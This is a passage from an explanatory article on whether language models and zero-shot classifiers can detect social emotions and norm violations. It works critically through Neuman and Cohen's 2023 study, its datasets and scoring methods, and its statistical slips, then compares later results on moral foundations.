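# Whether large language models can recognise social emotions and norm violations without being taught social norms

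## Social emotions, social norms and what counts as being taught them

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. They can often identify when a person in a story has behaved badly and which emotion the people involved are likely to feel. Neuman and Cohen (2023), in *AI for identifying social norm violation*, made an early case for this ability using a ready-made text classifier, and others have since tested newer models in other ways. How much each test shows about social knowledge depends on what its designers count as a norm, a social emotion and teaching.

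### Norms and violations

A social norm is a shared standard of what people in a group usually do or approve of. Psychologists call a standard of what people usually do a descriptive norm, and a standard of what people approve of an injunctive norm. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected everyday rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". That rule may reflect both kinds of norm, since hardly anyone in the building runs a blender at that hour and the neighbours would disapprove of anyone who did. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) described the two kinds as the "is" and "ought" meanings of "norm", and warned that people easily confuse them because what is approved is often also what is usual.

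Their experiments on littering separated the two. In one, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windshield wiper. The experimenters had either cleaned the garage floor or scattered rubbish on it. Nearly everyone disapproves of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same in both conditions, but 41% of visitors dropped the handbill in the dirty garage, compared with 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice drew visitors' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the gap widened to 54% versus 6%. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter, describes a 2021 replication that again found an effect of the clean or dirty surroundings. In the replication, however, a single piece of litter could be enough to lead people to drop more, whereas Cialdini and colleagues had expected it to make people more careful.

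A norm violation is an act that breaks a social norm, and norm adherence is an act that follows one. A violation need not do much damage or be a crime. For example, the owner of the blender has probably not broken any law.

Forbes and colleagues call their rules "descriptive" because they recorded the judgments people make and did not prescribe what is right, but in the terms of Cialdini and colleagues, "it is rude" states an injunctive norm. Most of the scenario collections that researchers use to test language models also test judgments of approval, so a good score is weak evidence that a model knows how common a behaviour is.

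### Social emotions and what they signal

A social emotion is an emotion about how people value one another, such as guilt, shame, embarrassment, pride, gratitude or anger at a wrongdoer. Psychologists have not settled on one definition, and *What's Social About Social Emotions?* finds earlier definitions inconsistent with one another. It counts an emotion as social if it depends on appraisals of social concerns. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of a situation, such as who is responsible for it. Sznycer, Sell and Lieberman (2021), in *Forms and Functions of the Social Emotions*, focus instead on what the emotions are for, and argue that a central function is to adjust how much people value each other. In their account, anger pushes another person to give your welfare more weight, and gratitude strengthens a relationship with someone who has shown that they value you. Shame limits the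 damage when others might think less of you, and pride helps you use opportunities to raise their opinion of you.

Guilt fits this scheme differently from shame, although summaries often treat the two as one. In *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, Sznycer (2019) argues that guilt arises when a person has given too little weight to someone who matters to them, whether or not anybody else finds out. Suppose the owner of the blender learns that the noise woke a friend's sick child upstairs. Guilt about the child's lost sleep leads the owner to apologise, while shame is about what the neighbours now think. Sznycer leaves open how embarrassment works.

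An older and still influential map is that of Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*. Haidt calls an emotion moral to the degree that events with no bearing on oneself can set it off, and that it moves people to act for the good of others or of the social order. He sorts the main ones into four families:

- contempt, anger and disgust, which condemn other people;
- shame, embarrassment and guilt, which concern the self;
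- compassion, which responds to suffering;
- gratitude and elevation, which praise other people.

Among the condemning emotions, American and Japanese participants in work that Haidt reviews paired anger with violations of rights and fairness, contempt with disrespect and neglect of duty, and disgust with violations of bodily purity. Among the self-conscious emotions, Western participants tend to report embarrassment after breaking a convention and shame after what they see as a moral failing. Haidt adds that most Asian cultures do not have separate words for shame and embarrassment. An English-language test that marks "ashamed" as wrong and "embarrassed" as right therefore relies on a distinction that much of the world does not make. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to study metanorms, which are shared expectations about who should react to a norm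 violation, and how.

According to *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride*, a 2025 systematic review, people usually feel these four emotions when they believe they have met or broken an important social or moral norm. Neuman and Cohen use this link to detect norm violations. Norms are countless and vary from place to place, but people respond to violations with a fairly small set of emotions. A program that can spot shame or guilt in a text might therefore find a violation without a list of rules.

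There is good evidence for the valuation account, at least for shame. Sznycer and colleagues (2016) asked one group of people how much shame they would feel if a discrediting description, such as being ungenerous, were true of them. Another group rated how badly they would think of someone else who fitted the description. The two sets of ratings rose and fell together across the scenarios, with correlations of 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel (1 would be a perfect correlation).

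But if shame follows devaluation, it does not need a violation. Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The true trigger of shame*. They asked American adults to imagine being a waiter who puts a $50 bill into the shared tip box and takes out $50 in change. In one version nobody was there. In another, two coworkers walked in and might have seen only the hand coming out of the box with money, and in a third the coworkers stared straight at it. The act was innocent in every version, but participants expected to feel more shame when the coworkers were more likely to suspect theft. In a second study, 57 women played a game in which each could contribute money to the group, and the experimenters then excluded some of them at random. Exclusion increased shame, but contributing little did not. Even the most generous players tended to feel ashamed when the others seemed to reject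 them.

So a tenant whom the neighbours wrongly blame for the blender may be as ashamed as the one who ran it. Sznycer raises a related worry about circular reasoning. Unless researchers can identify norms independently of shame, they can always infer a norm after the fact wherever they find shame. The same problem arises in machine tests if a researcher labels a story "norm violation" because its narrator felt ashamed. A model that gets the label right may then have shown only that it can recognise emotion.

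### Trust, care and the five moral foundations

Neuman and Cohen treat trust and care as categories of norm, though accounts of this research sometimes list them among the emotions that a model can recognise. They sort norms under ten headings, including politeness, loyalty, trust (being honest and reliable) and caring (looking after the people one values). Lying to a friend, for example, breaks a norm of trust, and the resulting emotions might be guilt in the liar and anger in the friend. The mix-up is understandable because one of the datasets in the study, from *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018), uses "trusting", "caring" and "faithful" as names of feelings.

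Care also appears in another, better-known list, the five moral foundations, which come from social psychology and which Forbes and colleagues, among others, use to label scenarios. Each foundation pairs a good with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. Waking the neighbours with a blender would most naturally fall under care, since it harms them slightly. If the house rules forbid noise before seven, an annotator may also label it under authority. Trust is not one of the five. A broken promise might be labelled under fairness or loyalty, depending on the annotator, so results for "trust" do not correspond to results for any single foundation.

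### What "without being taught" can mean

Researchers use phrases such as "without explicit training" for at least two different conditions, and readers easily hear a third.

The most common meaning is that the model got no labelled examples for the task at hand. Sorting texts into categories this way is called zero-shot classification. Neuman and Cohen do this using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They enter a text such as "I had a car accident" with the labels "good" and "bad", and the classifier estimates which label follows better from the text. In this example, it gave "bad" a probability of 0.823. One could enter the blender story with "polite" and "impolite" in the same way. The classifier is still a trained neural network, but its makers trained it on something else.

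A stricter meaning is that the model had no post-training. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then turn it into an assistant by further training on instructions, human preferences and rules. This later training can teach a good deal about social norms, because people who rate a model's answers will tend to prefer the considerate ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) defines a base model as one with no tuning on instructions, no reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that makes answers people prefer more likely) and no other adaptation. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other. A chat assistant that judges the blender story with no examples in front of it counts as untaught on the task, but its post-training may have taught it plenty about rudeness. A base model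 that reads ten labelled stories in its prompt before judging the eleventh has been taught the task, though it has had no post-training.

The third meaning, that the model never read anything about norms, does not hold for any large language model. Rashkin and colleagues noted in 2018 that developers train the most powerful language systems on scraped web pages, social media conversations and books, with little selection. Such text is full of advice, praise and blame. Forbes and colleagues took about 30,000 of their situations from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, another 32,000 from a forum for confessions, and 12,000 from the archive of the advice column Dear Abby. Fiction also conveys norms, for example when a character apologises to the neighbours for making noise at dawn. Researchers can test whether a model uses this scattered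 commentary to judge new cases, and how much the later stages of training add.

Several of the test collections are also public. If a model was trained on a web scrape from after their release, its training data may include the scenarios together with the answers, and its developers may not know.

### The scenario collections

EmpatheticDialogues, by Rashkin and colleagues, is one of five datasets that come up repeatedly. It holds 24,850 short conversations written by 810 American crowd workers, each built on a situation with one of 32 emotion labels. The worker picked the label first and then described a time when they had felt that way, so a label such as "ashamed" is the emotion the writer set out to describe, not an outside judge's assessment. Nobody asked the workers whether a norm had been broken.

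Neuman and Cohen describe Moral Stories as a collection of crowdsourced narratives, each with a norm, a situation, an intention, an action that follows the norm, an action that violates it, and a consequence for each action. In one story, a biologist named Sally wants a prestigious job and can take one at a firm that develops sustainable agriculture or at one that makes polluting fertilisers. Because every story includes both actions, the collection has equal numbers of actions that follow and violate norms.

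Social Chemistry 101 is the source of the blender example. Forbes and colleagues showed crowd workers 104,000 one-line situations and asked what rules of thumb came to mind, phrased as they would explain them to a five-year-old. This produced 292,000 rules, annotated for moral foundation, legality, cultural pressure and other features. Forbes and colleagues limit the scope to English-speaking cultures in North America.

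Alizadeh and colleagues describe two more datasets. ETHICS contains over 130,000 scenarios on justice, duty, virtue, usefulness and commonsense morality, written by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. It excludes items on which raters disagreed, so its answers are clear but it omits the cases people argue about. The Commonsense Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million judgments reformatted from Social Chemistry, the commonsense part of ETHICS, Moral Stories and a collection on social bias. Because the Norm Bank and ETHICS overlap, doing well on both is weaker evidence than doing well on two independent tests. Alizadeh and colleagues call the Commonsense Norm Bank "NormBank" in their tables, but that is also the name of a separate dataset.

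### Reading the scores

Suppose a model reads 200 scenarios, and human raters have judged that 40 of them contain a norm violation. The counts below are invented.

| | Model reports a violation | Model reports none | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation, according to raters | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No violation, according to raters | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 30 plus 140 out of 200, or 85%. Recall is the share of real violations that the model finds, 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its reported violations that are real, 30 out of 50, or 60%. A model that reported a violation in every scenario would have 100% recall but only 20% precision.

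That 20% is the base rate, the share of scenarios in the test set that are violations. If someone picked 50 of the 200 scenarios at random, about 10 would be real violations. Precision would be about 20%, the same as the base rate. Recall would be about 25%, because the guesser picked a quarter of the scenarios, and it would tend to rise if they picked more. A model's precision should therefore be compared with the base rate, and its recall with the share of scenarios it reports as violations. Accuracy can also mislead. A program that always answered "no violation" would score 80% here, only five points below the model, without finding a single violation. If 100 of the 200 scenarios were violations, the same program would score 50%.

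## The 2023 zero-shot study, step by step

Neuman and Cohen published their paper in *Scientific Reports* in May 2023. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it as part of a programme on communication between cultures. According to Ben-Gurion University's press release, *DARPA-funded project develops AI system to identify social norm violations*, DARPA regards cross-cultural misunderstanding as a threat to negotiations and a possible contributor to war. Earlier programs had mostly looked for violations of the rules of particular online communities, such as those on Reddit. Neuman and Cohen wanted a method that would work on everyday situations.

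The accuracies in the paper range from 64% to 95% across several tests, which differ in what counted as a right answer and in how much the software had learned from labelled cases.

### How the classifier turns words into scores

Nearly all the measurements came from one classifier, Hugging Face's *bart-large-mnli*, which anyone can download. It is BART, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, with further training on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. People marked whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This extra training in natural language inference did not teach the model to label emotions or norm violations.

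Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, proposed using models of this kind to sort texts. They reasoned that a person deciding whether a text is about sport forms a sentence such as "this text is about sports" and asks whether it is true. The classifier likewise takes the text as the premise and turns each label into a hypothesis, such as "This example is polite." It then produces three raw scores for each pair, for contradiction, neutrality and entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise).

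If only one label can be right, the software keeps the entailment score *e* of each label and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(label *i*) = exp(*e*ᵢ) / [exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*ₖ)]

In Hugging Face's example, "one day I will see the world", the label "travel" scores 0.994, and "cooking" and "dancing" score about 0.003 each. These scores add up to 1, as do Neuman and Cohen's scores for "John failed in his studies", which are 99% for "bad" and 1% for "good".

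Now take the blender at 5 am, with the labels "polite" and "impolite". Suppose the raw entailment scores are −1.0 for "polite" and 1.2 for "impolite" (both numbers are invented). Their exponentials are about 0.37 and 3.32, which add up to 3.69. "Polite" then gets a probability of 0.37/3.69, or 0.10, and "impolite" gets 0.90. Neuman and Cohen subtract the second from the first:

norm score = P("polite") − P("impolite") = 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80

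The score runs from −1 to 1, and they read a negative value as a sign of a norm violation.

With two labels, only the gap between the raw scores affects the result. If the raw scores had been −4.0 and −1.8, neither word would follow from the text, but the gap would still be 2.2 and the norm score still −0.80. A story unrelated to manners can therefore get a strong politeness score.

The software can also score each label separately, by weighing its entailment score against its contradiction score. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer advises against this where possible, because it is much easier to pick the best of several labels than to decide from a name alone whether one label applies. Another user shows that small changes in a label's wording can greatly change its score in this mode. For a sentence about bagels and cream cheese,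 a smaller model of the same type gave 0.60 to "food & drink", 0.47 to "food and drink", 0.12 to "Food and Drink" and 0.01 to "Foods & Drinks". Neuman and Cohen used one pair of words for each norm, so their choice of words may explain some of the differences between norms.

Earlier work also suggested that the method might struggle with emotions. Yin and colleagues tested it on 16,000 short texts, each labelled with one of nine emotions or "none". A model trained on MultiNLI scored 22.3 out of 100 on weighted F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Always choosing the most common label scored 5.9, and their best combination of models scored 25.2. One text, labelled as fear, was "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work". No word in it points to fear, so the reader has to infer it. Yin and colleagues used BERT, an older and smaller model than BART-large, so their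 scores do not predict how well Neuman and Cohen's classifier would do. But in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) found "huge variance" from one dataset to another in BERT models that used this method, so good results on one collection of texts may not carry over to another.

### Five emotions in 25 vignettes

Neuman and Cohen first checked whether the classifier could recognise emotions. They took 25 vignettes from *The emotion–valuation constellation* (Sznycer and Lukaszewski, 2019), which people had rated for pride, gratitude, guilt, anger and sadness. The classifier scored each vignette on the same five words. They counted a match when its top emotion was the one people had rated highest on average. It matched in 16 of the 25 vignettes, or 64%, compared with the 20% they expected from guessing. They stress that this figure measures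 agreement with the leading human answer, not the percentage of correct answers.

The binomial distribution gives the probability that a pure guesser would do this well. The probability of exactly *k* matches is

P(*k*) = C(25, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* vignettes from 25. For *k* = 16 this comes to 2,042,975 × 0.2¹⁶ × 0.8⁹, or about 0.0000018. Adding the probabilities of 17 to 25 matches gives 0.0000021, about two in a million. Neuman and Cohen print 0.0001797. That has the same digits as the probability of exactly 16 matches written as a percentage, 0.0001797%, so they seem to have lost a percent sign. The slip makes their evidence against guessing look almost a hundred times weaker than it is.

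Even so, 25 vignettes are too few for a precise estimate. For vignettes of this kind, the 95% confidence interval around the classifier's 64% agreement with people runs from about 44.5% to 80% (by Wilson's method).

Guessing among all five emotions is also an easy standard to beat, because a program could do better just by telling the pleasant emotions (pride and gratitude) from the unpleasant ones (guilt, anger and sadness). If each emotion was the leading answer in five vignettes, a program that always made this distinction but otherwise guessed would get about five of the ten pleasant vignettes and five of the fifteen unpleasant ones right, or 40% overall on average. It would reach 16 or more matches about once in 80 attempts. The result is therefore modest evidence that the classifier picked up more than valence, which is how good or bad a situation is. The test does not cover shame or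 embarrassment, although both are central to the rest of the study.

### Ten norms, and scores for 8,352 situations

Neuman and Cohen used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to suggest which norms people might have broken, but not to classify anything in the tests. They took almost 5,000 EmpatheticDialogues situations labelled embarrassment, shame or guilt and set each one in an imaginary conversation. GPT-3 first explained why the speaker felt that way and then completed a sentence that began "The social norm that I violated is". Neuman read the results for a sample of 300 situations and sorted the norms into ten categories: competence, politeness, trust, discipline, caring, agreeableness, success, conformity, decency and loyalty.

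The prompt assumes that the speaker has broken a norm. In the paper's example, a man has lost a fight and feels more humiliated by the defeat than by the glass in his head and the temporary blindness in one eye. GPT-3 has to name a norm that he violated, although losing a fight does not obviously violate one. Categories such as competence and success cover cases like this, but they stretch the idea of a norm violation to include doing badly. The university's press release adds to the confusion by calling all ten categories "social emotions".

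Neuman and Cohen then turned each category into a pair of opposites, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", and calculated norm scores as in the blender example. They compared situations labelled guilt, shame or embarrassment with situations labelled pride or gratitude. One narrator found out that her husband had cheated on her, slept with a friend of his, and was ashamed of it. Another was proud of coming first among 300 students. They removed every situation that named its emotion, so that the classifier couldn't just find the word in the text. This left 8,352 situations, 4,731 with a negative label and 3,621 with a positive one.

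The researchers predicted that the proud and grateful situations would score higher than the others, and that the guilty, ashamed and embarrassed ones would score below zero. The proud and grateful situations did score higher on all ten norms, and the negative ones scored below zero on every norm except caring, possibly because people who feel guilty about hurting someone often sound as if they care. This exception fits poorly with the later claim that such systems recognise violations of trust and care best, which is based on a separate test of which norm was broken.

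Neuman and Cohen report a Kruskal–Wallis test for eight of the norms, which ranks all the situations by score and checks whether the groups differ. Dividing the test statistic by the number of situations minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks associated with the emotion label. That share is 71% for competence, 69% for loyalty, 68% for politeness and 63% for discipline, with the other four norms in between. These relationships are strong but suspiciously similar. A story about coming first in a class has a lot to do with competence and very little to do with loyalty. If the classifier could tell which norm each story involved, some pairs of words should have separated the groups much better than others. The similarity suggests that all the pairs mostly measured how good or bad the story was.

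In a short commentary in *Social psychology*, Marmolejo-Ramos and Tejada (2023) wrote that the models classified positive emotions better than negative ones in this test. However, Neuman and Cohen only compared scores and did not calculate accuracy for either group. The proud and grateful situations scored higher because a high score means norm adherence.

### Rules for separating violation from adherence

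Neuman and Cohen next looked for simple formulas that could sort the same 8,352 situations into violation and adherence. They preferred them because social scientists can understand simple formulas, whereas a more complex model may predict better without showing how. They say high performance was not their aim.

Each situation had 22 scores. Ten were for social emotions and ten were the norm scores. Another came from a separate sentiment tool, which measures how positive or negative a text is, and the last was the zero-shot classifier's probability of "bad" minus its probability of "good". A search program modelled on evolution then generated candidate formulas from these scores, combined and altered them, and kept those that sorted the situations best. It used 66% of the situations to develop the formulas and the rest to test them. The program ran ten times, for 1,000 generations each, and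 a length limit kept the formulas to one or two scores.

The ten resulting rules averaged 94% accuracy on the test situations and 96% precision. Always answering "violation" would have been right about 57% of the time. Most of the rules used scores for shame, guilt, embarrassment or anger, and none used a norm score.

The circularity problem that Sznycer raised weakens this result as evidence that social emotions signal norm violations. Neuman and Cohen counted every situation labelled guilt, shame or embarrassment as a violation, so the man who lost the fight would count as a violator if he was ashamed. A rule that adds the classifier's scores for shame and guilt is therefore predicting emotion labels from emotion scores. Its 95% accuracy shows that the classifier can separate these emotions from pride and gratitude.

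### Trying the rules on other collections

Neuman and Cohen dropped three rules as duplicates and applied the remaining seven to two datasets whose labels do not depend on emotions. They left the formulas unchanged but trained a decision tree for each dataset, a simple program that learns cut-off points from labelled examples, to turn the rule scores into answers. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the cases, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every case has been tested.

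The Moral Stories test used 12,000 actions that follow a norm and 12,000 that violate one. The Social Chemistry test used 5,934 illegal actions and an equal number of legal ones, matched on features such as the moral foundation involved. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests. The table gives each rule's accuracy in the search on EmpatheticDialogues and in the two later tests.

| Scores used in the rule | EmpatheticDialogues | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
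|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shame and anger | 95% | 70% | 73% |
| Sentiment tool | 89% | 68% | 70% |
| Shame | 95% | 67% | 77% |
| Bad minus good | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| Shame and guilt | 95% | 66% | 80% |
| Guilt and embarrassment | 94% | 66% | 77% |
| Guilt and embarrassment, with slightly different weights | 94% | 66% | 77% |
| Average | 94% | 68% | 76% |

Accuracy fell sharply when emotion labels no longer defined what counted as a violation. On Moral Stories, the average rule was only 18 percentage points above guessing. A decision tree that could use all 22 scores reached 78%, and boosting, a more powerful method that combines many small trees, reached 79%.

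The task was difficult partly because the classifier received only the action. In the story about Sally the biologist, its input included her going to work for a fertiliser company, but not the norm against helping companies pollute or the fact that the fertilisers later polluted the land. Without that information, a person might not call her action a violation either. The test therefore measures how often an action looks wrong by itself, not how well the classifier checks behaviour against a norm.

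On Social Chemistry, a decision tree that used the seven rule scores together reached 82%, compared with an average of 76% for the single rules. Neuman and Cohen report 89% accuracy, 87% precision and 84% recall for a tree that used all 22 scores. These figures are inconsistent, because when half the cases are violations, that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 86%. At least one of the three is probably a misprint.

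The Social Chemistry test is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it treats "illegal" as "violation" and "legal" as "adherence". A system that flagged the 5 am blender as a norm violation would lose a point if the label was "legal". An 80% score on this test means the system can often tell illegal acts from legal ones, including some legal acts that most people would disapprove of.

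### How much of the study was zero-shot

Neuman and Cohen never trained BART itself on emotions or norms, so all its scores were zero-shot. They used its output directly for the vignettes and the ten norm scores, with no labelled examples of the task. Every step from the search for rules onwards used labelled examples. The search learned from roughly 5,500 labelled situations, and the decision trees learned from thousands of labelled actions in each of the two later datasets.

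A decision tree with a single rule score can learn little more than where to divide one scale, so the averages of 68% and 76% mostly reflect the zero-shot scores. A tree with 22 scores can learn which combinations are typical of illegal actions, so the rise from 68% to 78% on Moral Stories may owe a good deal to ordinary supervised training. Neuman and Cohen could have classified actions without labels by calling an action a violation whenever "bad" was more probable than "good", but they do not report how well that works.

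The rules carried over from personal anecdotes to short descriptions of actions with their formulas unchanged. This is better evidence that they are generally useful than a high score on the data used to derive them. But the rules could be detecting either norm violations or something that often accompanies them.

### Valence as a shortcut

The most likely candidate is valence. All three emotions that stood for violation are unpleasant, and both that stood for adherence are pleasant, so a program could sort the situations well by checking only whether something good or bad had happened. The bad-minus-good score did this with 94% accuracy, and it was also the best single rule on Moral Stories, at 73%. Even the sentiment tool, which was not built to recognise social emotions, reached 89% on EmpatheticDialogues.

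With the weights in the paper, the bad-minus-good rule is

violation score = 0.56 × [P("bad") − P("good")] + 0.57

A clearly good text scores close to 0, which stands for adherence, and a clearly bad text scores slightly above 1, where 1 stands for violation. The classifier rated "I had a car accident" 0.823 "bad" and so 0.177 "good", which gives a violation score of 0.56 × (0.823 − 0.177) + 0.57, or about 0.93. The rule would almost certainly count the accident as a norm violation, although the driver may have done nothing wrong.

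Neuman and Cohen note that some unpleasant emotions, such as jealousy, do not signal violations, so they limited themselves to emotions that theory connects with social valuation. But they did not compare situations involving guilt or shame with those involving jealousy or sadness, which EmpatheticDialogues also contains. That comparison would have kept valence roughly constant. If the rules had still worked, the case for social emotions as a signal of violations would have been much stronger.

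The shortcut is easier to see in Neuman and Cohen's next paper, *A Dataset of 10,000 Situations for Research in Computational Social Sciences* (2023), which used a different set of scores on the same three collections. They started from 100 descriptions of situations, such as "The situation is potentially enjoyable" and "Someone is criticizing you", most of which came from a psychological questionnaire. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 examples of each. Neuman and Cohen trained a small classifier to recognise each description from 20 of its examples, then used the 100 resulting scores to train a boosting model. Its accuracy was 90% on the emotion-labelled situations, 73% on Moral Stories and 84% on Social Chemistry.

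Neuman and Cohen also searched for simple rules to classify the emotion-labelled situations, and these reached 87%. Eight of the ten rules used only whether desires could be gratified and whether the situation could arouse positive emotions. Neither description refers to a norm or to another person's opinion. Neuman and Cohen take the rules as a sign that their scores make sense, since a person who has spilled coffee on the boss's new suit is unlikely to be enjoying a promotion. The rules also show that a program can separate "violation" from "adherence" in this collection almost entirely by how pleasant the situation is.

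Valence does not explain everything, though. On Social Chemistry, the rule based on shame and guilt reached 80%, compared with 77% for bad minus good and 70% for the sentiment tool. With nearly 12,000 actions, a difference of three points is unlikely to be chance. In the later paper, the description that someone is breaking rules had more than five times the weight of any other in separating illegal from legal actions. Many legal actions in that collection are unpleasant or unkind, so a score that distinguishes broken rules from other bad things is useful. The vignettes also gave some evidence that the classifier could distinguish emotions of the same valence.

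English speakers use "bad" for both misfortune and misconduct. The classifier may have given "bad" a high probability for a theft because theft is wrong and for an accident because accidents hurt people. Some of the success of the bad-minus-good rule could therefore reflect moral judgment. The rule beat the sentiment tool by five points on Moral Stories, which fits this explanation, but the study has no test that separates the two senses. Such a test would need misfortunes in which nobody is at fault and violations that turn out well for everyone.

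### Stated limits and later work

Neuman and Cohen describe their results as preliminary and limit them to the datasets, theories and methods they chose. They tested a limited number of norms and did not look at personal norms, the standards individuals set for themselves. They say they do not aim to produce universal findings from texts from a particular culture. They think the method could be adapted to other cultures, but did not test it on texts in other languages.

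They applied the approach to fiction in *Identifying social norm violation in movie plots*, published in December 2023. The paper provides a tool that humanities researchers can use to screen texts, average embarrassment scores for 3,059 film plots, and 6,806 embarrassing situations from films, each with a hypothesised norm that someone violated. Comedies such as *Borat* and *American Pie* suit this approach because much of their humour comes from people behaving badly in public. But this method, too, infers the norm from the embarrassment, and characters in comedies are often embarrassed by bad luck or by something another person has done.

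*Social Norms in Cinema* (2024), by a different group, looks for cultural differences by comparing how people express shame and pride in films from two major industries. It treats the situations that evoke these emotions as clues to unstated norms. Researchers can then check these candidate norms against what people in that culture say they approve of.

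## Whether accuracy was highest on violations of trust and care

In their 2023 commentary, Marmolejo-Ramos and Tejada wrote that violations of "trust, caring, loyalty and conformity were best classified by the models". Neuman and Cohen named those four norms, together with anger, as the inputs that most influenced a classifier, but they did not report that violations of those norms were classified best. The classifier sorted violations into four categories, and care is the only one of the four norms with a corresponding category.

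### Influence and accuracy

For this test, Neuman and Cohen selected 4,007 illegal actions from Social Chemistry 101 that annotators had labelled with exactly one moral foundation. Of these, 2,024 were labelled care, 1,070 fairness, 508 authority, 375 sanctity and only 30 loyalty, probably because few betrayals are crimes. The researchers left out loyalty because it was so rare, then trained a boosting model to predict the foundation of the remaining 3,977 actions from the 22 scores they had used in their other tests.

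The model could not have been most accurate on violations of trust, conformity or loyalty, because none of these was a possible answer. Care was a possible answer, but the influential input was the norm score for caring, not the care category.

The small trees in a boosting model split the cases at cut-offs on the scores. Software usually measures a score's influence by adding up how much the splits on that score reduce the model's errors. Suppose forging a cheque gets a much lower trust score than drunk driving. The trees can then use the trust score to put the forgery under fairness and the driving under care. This would give the trust score a lot of influence, but that influence would not measure how often the model gets either category right.

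Influence is also hard to divide between inputs that contain similar information, as the ten norm scores seem to. If the trees can use either of two scores, they may mostly use one, and the other will appear unimportant. The order of the top five inputs is therefore weak evidence even about which norms affect the model's predictions.

### Results for the four categories

The table gives Neuman and Cohen's figures for each category, followed by two columns calculated from them. The false-alarm rate is the share of actions from the other three categories that the model wrongly put in this one. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing without reading the text and 1 for a perfect classifier.

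| Foundation | Base rate | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Care | 51% | 90% | 75% | 31% | 0.59 |
| Fairness | 27% | 71% | 71% | 11% | 0.60 |
| Authority | 13% | 42% | 78% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Sanctity | 9% | 31% | 53% | 3% | 0.28 |

Care has the highest recall, but authority has the highest precision. Neuman and Cohen compare the categories by subtracting the base rate from recall. By that measure, fairness has the largest gain, at 44 percentage points, followed by care at 39.

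That comparison is flawed because a program that always answered "care" would gain 49 points. The model did give that answer too often. It correctly identified about 1,822 care violations (90% of 2,024) with a precision of 75%, so it must have answered "care" about 2,429 times (1,822 / 0.75). That is 61% of its answers, although only 51% of the actions were care violations. Care and fairness score equally on Youden's J, which allows for this tendency.

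The model's overall accuracy follows from the base rates and the recall figures:

accuracy = 0.509 × 0.90 + 0.269 × 0.71 + 0.128 × 0.42 + 0.094 × 0.31 ≈ 0.73

The 73% accuracy is a real improvement on the 51% that a program would get by always answering "care". It is also some of the better evidence in the study that the scores contain more than valence. Every action in this test was illegal, so telling good from bad would not have helped a program much. But the result is not zero-shot, because the boosting model learned from about 3,200 labelled actions in each round of testing. The test also left out every action that annotators had placed under more than one foundation, and these are likely to be harder to classify.

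### Care and loyalty in newer tests

Later work also finds high recall for care, but it contradicts the claim about loyalty. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, asked several models which moral foundations appeared in Reddit comments and tweets. Claude Sonnet 4 identified 68% of the Reddit comments about care and 75% of the tweets. For loyalty it identified 47% and 32%, and for sanctity 31% and 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini identified only about a fifth of the loyalty texts in each dataset. The texts include praise for loyal or caring behaviour as well as complaints about violations, so they test whether a model detects a moral topic.

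When false alarms are taken into account, care does not always score highest, and the order of the foundations depends on the texts as well as the model. For Claude Sonnet 4, Youden's J was 0.49 for care and 0.31 for fairness on Reddit, but 0.41 for care and 0.48 for fairness on Twitter. Skórski and Landowska also trained a smaller model, DeBERTa, on labelled examples and measured how often it would rank a random text that expresses a foundation above a random text that does not. On this measure, fairness was the lowest of the five foundations on Reddit (0.83) and the highest on Twitter (0.91).

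The number of misses also depends on how researchers settle disagreements between annotators. In *The Moral Gap*, a text counted as expressing a foundation if even one annotator said it did, so a model could agree with most annotators and still be marked wrong. A month later, in *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) instead modelled the disagreements statistically, using more than 250,000 annotations. They found that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick missed far fewer moral values than human annotators did.

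Care also did not stand out in the internal activity of two small open models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could identify each of six moral foundations from that activity about equally well, though with only 8 to 16 test examples per foundation.

### Violations and adherence in the 2023 study

Whether models recognise violations better than adherence is a separate question. The study shows no general advantage for positive emotions, although the commentary claims that the models classified them better than negative ones. The norm scores cannot test that claim, but the rules that Neuman and Cohen found later allow a rough check, because a rule's recall on both kinds of situation can be calculated from its accuracy, its precision and the number of situations of each kind. The rules based on guilt and embarrassment correctly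 classified about 96% of the proud and grateful situations and 92% of the others. The rule based on shame alone correctly classified about 93% and 96% respectively.

The calculation is simpler for Moral Stories and the legal and illegal actions from Social Chemistry, because half the cases in each test were violations. Accuracy is then the average of the two recall figures, so

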